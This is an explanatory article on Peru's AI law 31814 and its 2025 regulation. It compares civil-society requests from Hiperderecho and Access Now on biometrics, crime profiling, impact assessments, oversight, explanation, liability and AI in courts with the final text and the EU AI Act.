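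Congressman Jiménez Heredia's February 2026 bill, *Proyecto de ley que complementa y fortalece el marco de gobernanza*, went further. It would have the secretariat run a compulsory register of high-risk systems in the public and private sectors, open to the public except for trade secrets, personal data and national security matters. Entries would include safeguards and serious incidents. The register is closer to what Access Now and Hiperderecho wanted, though it would leave out lower-risk state systems and would not require training data details or a machine-readable format. The bill would also require internal and external audits of high-risk systems.

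Jiménez Heredia's bill also addresses the missing penalties. It would add an article to Law 31814 letting authorities punish breaches of the law or its regulation under each sector's existing penalty regime. Sanctions would then have a basis in statute, which a decree cannot provide. The secretariat would still have no power to impose them, and a breach might go unpunished in a sector whose regime has no suitable penalty. The bill provides no additional funding for the register or the audits and, like the other two bills, would keep supervision inside the prime minister's office.

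## Which rights protections did Hiperderecho ask for, and which did Peru adopt?

Law 31814 does not entitle anyone to learn why a machine made a decision about them, to challenge the decision or to obtain a remedy. Congress mentioned human rights in the law's purpose and privacy among its principles, but went no further. Gaspar Clavo compared the principles with the ten in UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which the bill's explanatory statement had cited. She found only two of the ten in the law, privacy and the participation of different groups in governance. Congress left out non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight and accountability.

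Peru's data protection law, Law 29733, fills part of this gap. People can ask to see the data an organisation holds on them, correct it, object to its use and claim compensation for violations. They also have a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on data processing that evaluates their personality or conduct. This right has exceptions for contracts and for recruitment to public bodies, but people can still defend their point of view in those cases. In *La inteligencia artificial en el Perú*, Espinoza Montero (2026) examines privacy duties throughout the life cycles of both the data and the AI system, not only at the final decision.

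The same law gives sensitive data extra protection. Torres (2026) points out in *Reconocimiento facial en edificios* that an owners' association that installs facial recognition in its building is processing sensitive information, so it still has responsibilities after buying the equipment. But the law does not cover state databases where the processing is strictly necessary for public security or criminal investigation, an area where Access Now and Hiperderecho wanted some of their strictest bans.

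### The requests and the results

The 2024 comments contain seven main requests on individual rights.

| Request | First draft (May 2024) | 2025 regulation | EU AI Act (as adopted in 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban biometric recognition in public spaces for any purpose | High risk | Bans real-time identification "for the categorization" of people, except to authenticate digital identity or for "preliminary investigation" of listed serious crimes | Bans live remote identification by police, except to find specific victims or missing people, prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes |
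| Ban crime-risk profiling of individuals | High risk | Bans predictions based on profiles or personality, but allows support for human assessment based on "objective and verifiable facts" | Bans predictions based "solely" on profiles or personality, with a similar exception |
| Ban subliminal techniques without requiring harm | Ban applies when considerable harm is "likely" | Bans deceptive or manipulative influence, with no condition about harm in the entry itself | Ban requires actual or reasonably likely "significant harm" |
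| Ban social scoring without requiring harm | Ban requires a harmful effect, plus unrelated data or disproportionate treatment | Ban requires "discriminatory or disproportionate" results that violate fundamental rights | Ban requires unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated context |
| Require human rights impact assessments | Refers to undefined "ethical impact studies" | Compulsory for public bodies' high-risk systems, voluntary for companies | Compulsory for most high-risk uses by public bodies and private providers of public services, and for credit scoring and life and health insurance |
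| Make human oversight the rule for high-risk systems | General principle applies "when circumstances warrant it", but high-risk duties include human control | General principle for all systems, with specific duties for high-risk decisions in certain sectors | Compulsory for all high-risk systems |
| Make explanations technically possible and tie them to liability | Right to an explanation and a separate article on liability | Explanation of decisions that affect human rights, but no article on liability | Right to an explanation for most listed high-risk uses, but no rules on civil liability |

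A match between the final text and a request does not show that Hiperderecho caused the change, because many others commented and the government published a second draft in between. The government allowed 30 days for written comments on the first draft and only 18 on the second. Gaspar Clavo called on the government to publish all the comments and a report on who had taken part, which would make influence easier to trace.

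### Biometrics and criminal profiles

The first draft classed biometric identification and categorization as high-risk without defining either term. Access Now and Hiperderecho proposed defining identification as comparing a person's physical or behavioural traits with an existing database to find out who the person is, and categorization as using such traits to assign the person to a group. The two organizations also argued that nobody can verify software that claims to detect political preference, sexual orientation or emotions, and that the government should ban it.

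In 2025 the government adopted some of the protections Hiperderecho had asked for. It banned the use of biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. It classified inferring emotions at work or in schools only as high-risk, while the EU bans it. Both Peru and the EU make exceptions for medical and safety purposes.

The first draft would have allowed crime-prediction software that estimated how likely someone was to offend or reoffend, or that built criminal profiles from large volumes of data. Access Now and Hiperderecho argued that this would criminalise certain kinds of people before any trial and violate the presumption of innocence. They also argued that monitoring people who had served their sentences would undermine rehabilitation, which is the purpose of punishment under Peru's constitution. The data could be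 true or false and come from any source, even though the authorities need a court order to intercept private communications.

The 2025 regulation largely meets this request. On paper, its ban is stricter than the European one because it does not require proof that a prediction rests "solely" on a profile. Neither ban covers software that predicts crime by neighbourhood. The Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros also seems to have made a drafting error. The exception for software that supports human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime refers to the paragraph on biometric identification instead of the one on crime prediction. Police could try to use this error to justify wider use of biometrics.

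### An example: live facial recognition in a public square

Suppose the police install cameras in a busy square in Lima and compare every passing face, in real time, with a list of wanted people.

Law 31814 does not ban any use of AI, so it would not prevent this. The data protection law would offer limited help because it has an exception for policing.

Under the first draft, the cameras would have been legal, subject to the duties for high-risk systems.

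The ban proposed by Access Now and Hiperderecho would have stopped the project. It covered automated recognition of faces, gait, voices and other human traits in public spaces, "regardless of the purpose". The proposed article did not limit the ban to real-time recognition, although they explained it that way, so it would also have covered searches of recorded footage. Read literally, it would even have applied to someone using face recognition to unlock a phone in a park.

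The 2025 regulation starts with a ban, but the exceptions could allow most of what the police want. They can use real-time identification in preliminary investigations of:

- crimes against life and health, such as murder, contract killing, serious injury and femicide
- crimes against liberty, including searches for missing people in cases such as kidnapping and trafficking
- aggravated robbery, extortion and other property crimes
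- crimes against the public administration
- money laundering, drug trafficking and illegal mining
- crimes against human dignity or sexual freedom
- offences under the organised crime law

A city the size of Lima will almost always have an open investigation into one of these. The police could not use the exception just to deter pickpockets, but the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros did not require a judge's approval, limits on time and area, or the deletion of faces that match nobody.

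Another problem is that the ban refers to identification "for the categorization" of people, although identification and categorization are different operations. The police could argue that matching faces against a wanted list does not categorize anyone and is therefore legal even without an exception. Biometric identification is also no longer on the high-risk list, so the duty to assess the cameras' impact would depend on the general clause about dangerous uses. The separate ban on mass surveillance might still apply if the cameras had no legal basis or a disproportionate effect on rights.

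Under the EU AI Act, the police would need a national law that allowed such searches and a purpose on the short list of exceptions. They would also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights and get approval from a judge or an independent authority, with limits on time, place and the people sought. In an emergency, they could start before getting approval but would have to request it within 24 hours. Unlike the European ban, the Peruvian one is not limited to law enforcement.

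The public-security case for exceptions is that officers cannot remember thousands of faces and that the first hours matter in a kidnapping. Gaspar Clavo herself describes public safety in Peru as a critical, structural problem. Officers can also treat a facial recognition match as a lead to check rather than as proof of guilt.

Access Now and Hiperderecho reply that these systems violate the presumption of innocence and inhibit people's behaviour out of proportion to the systems' purpose. They also see security exceptions as a guide to avoiding the rules. Their objection is strong against the Peruvian list, which ranges from kidnapping to crimes against the public administration. It is less convincing against a brief, judge-approved search for a kidnapped child, which the 2024 comments do not discuss. CELE likewise warns that ambiguities in the regulation could weaken anonymity in public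 spaces and the limits on state surveillance.

### Manipulation without proof of harm

The first draft banned subliminal and deliberately deceptive techniques only when they were likely to cause considerable harm. Access Now and Hiperderecho argued that bypassing a person's consciousness violates freedom of thought and human dignity regardless of the result. They added that the harm condition wrongly implied such manipulation could be good for people.

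The government removed this condition from the entry on manipulation, making the ban broader than the European one. But it also defined banned uses in general as those with an "irreversible, significant and negative" impact on rights or well-being. A company accused of manipulation could argue that this definition restores the requirement of harm.

The two organisations used the same reasoning about social scoring, since they believe that trying to rate people's reliability in itself violates those people's rights. The government did not accept this. It extended the ban to ratings based on any type of data, but only where the results violate fundamental rights, so people may have to suffer the consequences before they can show that a rating was illegal.

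### Ethics or human rights?

Access Now and Hiperderecho complained that the first draft mentioned ethics too often and too vaguely. They accepted ethics as a guide for reflection, but noted that it is a branch of philosophy that starts from doubt and does not have to reach a conclusion. An inventory by the civil society organisation AlgorithmWatch listed more than 170 ethical initiatives on AI. The two organisations therefore argued that officials and companies should justify their actions by law and human rights, which ethics should not displace.

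This is why they objected to the draft's "ethical impact studies", whose aims and scope the government had not explained. They asked for human rights impact assessments before a system is deployed, to identify its dangers and provide evidence for classifying it.

In these assessments, as Gaspar Clavo describes them, assessors establish what the system does and whom it affects, identify risks to rights such as privacy and equality, weigh those risks and plan how to reduce them. She wants organisations to do this before, during and after development and deployment. An assessment made only afterwards may amount to "ethics washing", or symbolic compliance, while one made only at the start misses problems that appear when the system changes. UNESCO's 2025 report on Peru also recommended compulsory assessments in critical sectors, and neither draft of the regulation included them.

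The final version requires public bodies, at least, to analyse the impact of a high-risk system on fundamental rights before they develop or introduce it. They do not have to publish the analysis, consult the people affected or repeat it later. If they find a danger, they must reduce it, but the Presidencia del Consejo de Ministros did not specify when they should abandon the project. In the EU, anyone required to do an assessment must notify the supervisory authority of the results and update the assessment when relevant facts change.

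Companies can choose whether to do the analysis, and their incentive is official recognition. León Pacheco includes impact analysis among the key measures for both sectors without mentioning that it is optional for companies. For the separate duties of companies, she refers readers to a September 2025 Hiperderecho post by Gaspar Clavo. The post's title is a question about whether the regulation brings new guarantees against the misuse of AI.

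### Oversight, explanation and remedy

The first draft's general principle required human oversight only when circumstances warranted it. Access Now and Hiperderecho argued that this made oversight the exception, and asked the government to require it for all high-risk systems. They acknowledged that this was mainly a correction of form, because another article already required human control of those systems. They also wanted the government to specify who would oversee the systems, what qualifications they would need and how the oversight would be verified.

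The first draft gave users the right to ask how a system worked and how it reached a result. The two organisations called this right fundamental, but warned that it would have no practical effect unless developers built systems from the start with the technical means to explain them, and experts had not agreed on standards for doing so. They also wanted the government to connect explanations to civil and criminal liability, because an injured person may need to know how a system worked to prove who was responsible.

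The second draft was a setback on all these points. Gaspar Clavo found that the government had removed human oversight and replaced explainability with "predictability", the ability to anticipate a model's results. She considered predictability unworkable. The government had also deleted an article that made deployers liable for violations of fundamental rights and let injured people take action against providers, distributors and importers.

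In the final version, the government restored the provisions on human oversight and explanations but not the article on liability. A general principle requires human oversight of all AI systems. For high-risk systems, trained staff must be able to stop, correct or overrule decisions that have a significant impact in health, education, justice, finance, and access to basic programmes and services. This list omits employment, although hiring and dismissal software is high-risk. A rejected job applicant may therefore have to rely on the general principle, which does not require trained staff.

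The duty to explain applies when a system "makes decisions" that affect human rights. A public office could try to avoid the duty by claiming that its software only makes recommendations and that an official decides, even if the official approves every recommendation. The explanation must be in language that the user can understand, but the government left the details of how developers should make this possible to guidelines from the digital government secretariat.

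People can report harm to several authorities, but the regulation creates no right to have a person reconsider a decision and no specific right to compensation. The EU AI Act does not settle liability either, and the European Commission withdrew a separate liability proposal in 2025. A bill by Jiménez Heredia, published by Peru's Congress, would come closer to Hiperderecho's request for a link with liability. It would require a system's purpose, general criteria, relevant data sources, level of human intervention and responsible officials to be identifiable and explainable, so that authorities could attribute responsibility for the results.

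### AI in the courts

The first draft excluded the judiciary but classed software that helps judges interpret facts or law as high-risk. Access Now and Hiperderecho pointed out the contradiction and asked the government to limit the regulation to public administration. They cited the separation of powers and argued that courts need their own rules because they have different priorities and create different risks. Their example was Justo, a pilot project for drafting certain court orders that do not decide the merits of a case. If the entry on courts remained, they asked for close human supervision and specific safeguards.

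Gaspar Clavo traces part of the problem to Law 31814, in which Congress promoted AI in the justice system without specifying what it was supposed to improve. If the aim was to reduce delays, legislators should have asked whether less harmful measures would work as well, and weighed the benefits against risks such as biased data, invented precedents and the lack of a way to challenge automated decisions.

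Congress also failed to consult the courts, although the judiciary had been publicising its use of AI in gender violence cases since 2021. According to Gaspar Clavo's study, the first committee asked seven public bodies and a business association for their opinion. The public bodies included research centres of the navy and the army, but the committee asked no judicial body, university or civil society group. Congress did not invite the organisation Gaspar Clavo works for either, but the list of invitations supports her criticism.

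She found the executive's process more open, with a public online session on the first draft and three discussion meetings on the second. But she still considered the provisions on courts dangerously broad. Both drafts could have allowed software to evaluate evidence, determine criminal responsibility, or help decide whether a woman at risk of violence should receive protection.

The last of these uses already exists. Derechos Digitales and Hiperderecho's *Amauta.Pro* examines a system that the Superior Court of Lima Norte introduced in September 2024 to help issue protection measures, such as restraining orders, in gender violence cases. A mistake could leave a victim without protection or restrict the freedom of someone who poses no threat.

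The 2025 regulation covers the judiciary, but its high-risk list has no entry on courts. A system like Amauta.Pro would be high-risk only if it met the general clause about dangerous uses. If a court decided it did not, the court could skip the impact analysis and the specific duties on human oversight. The EU AI Act expressly classifies software that helps judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk.

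In *Entre celeridad y garantías*, Cirilo Mel considers Peru's existing rules on AI in the courts scant and the pending bills insufficient, and says even strong rules would not rule out harmful influences on the results. Gaspar Clavo examined six bills on AI in the courts and the wider public sector. One was a constitutional amendment to make the use of AI a principle of the justice system, which the ombudsman and the national science council opposed. None of the six bills had got past committee when she wrote.
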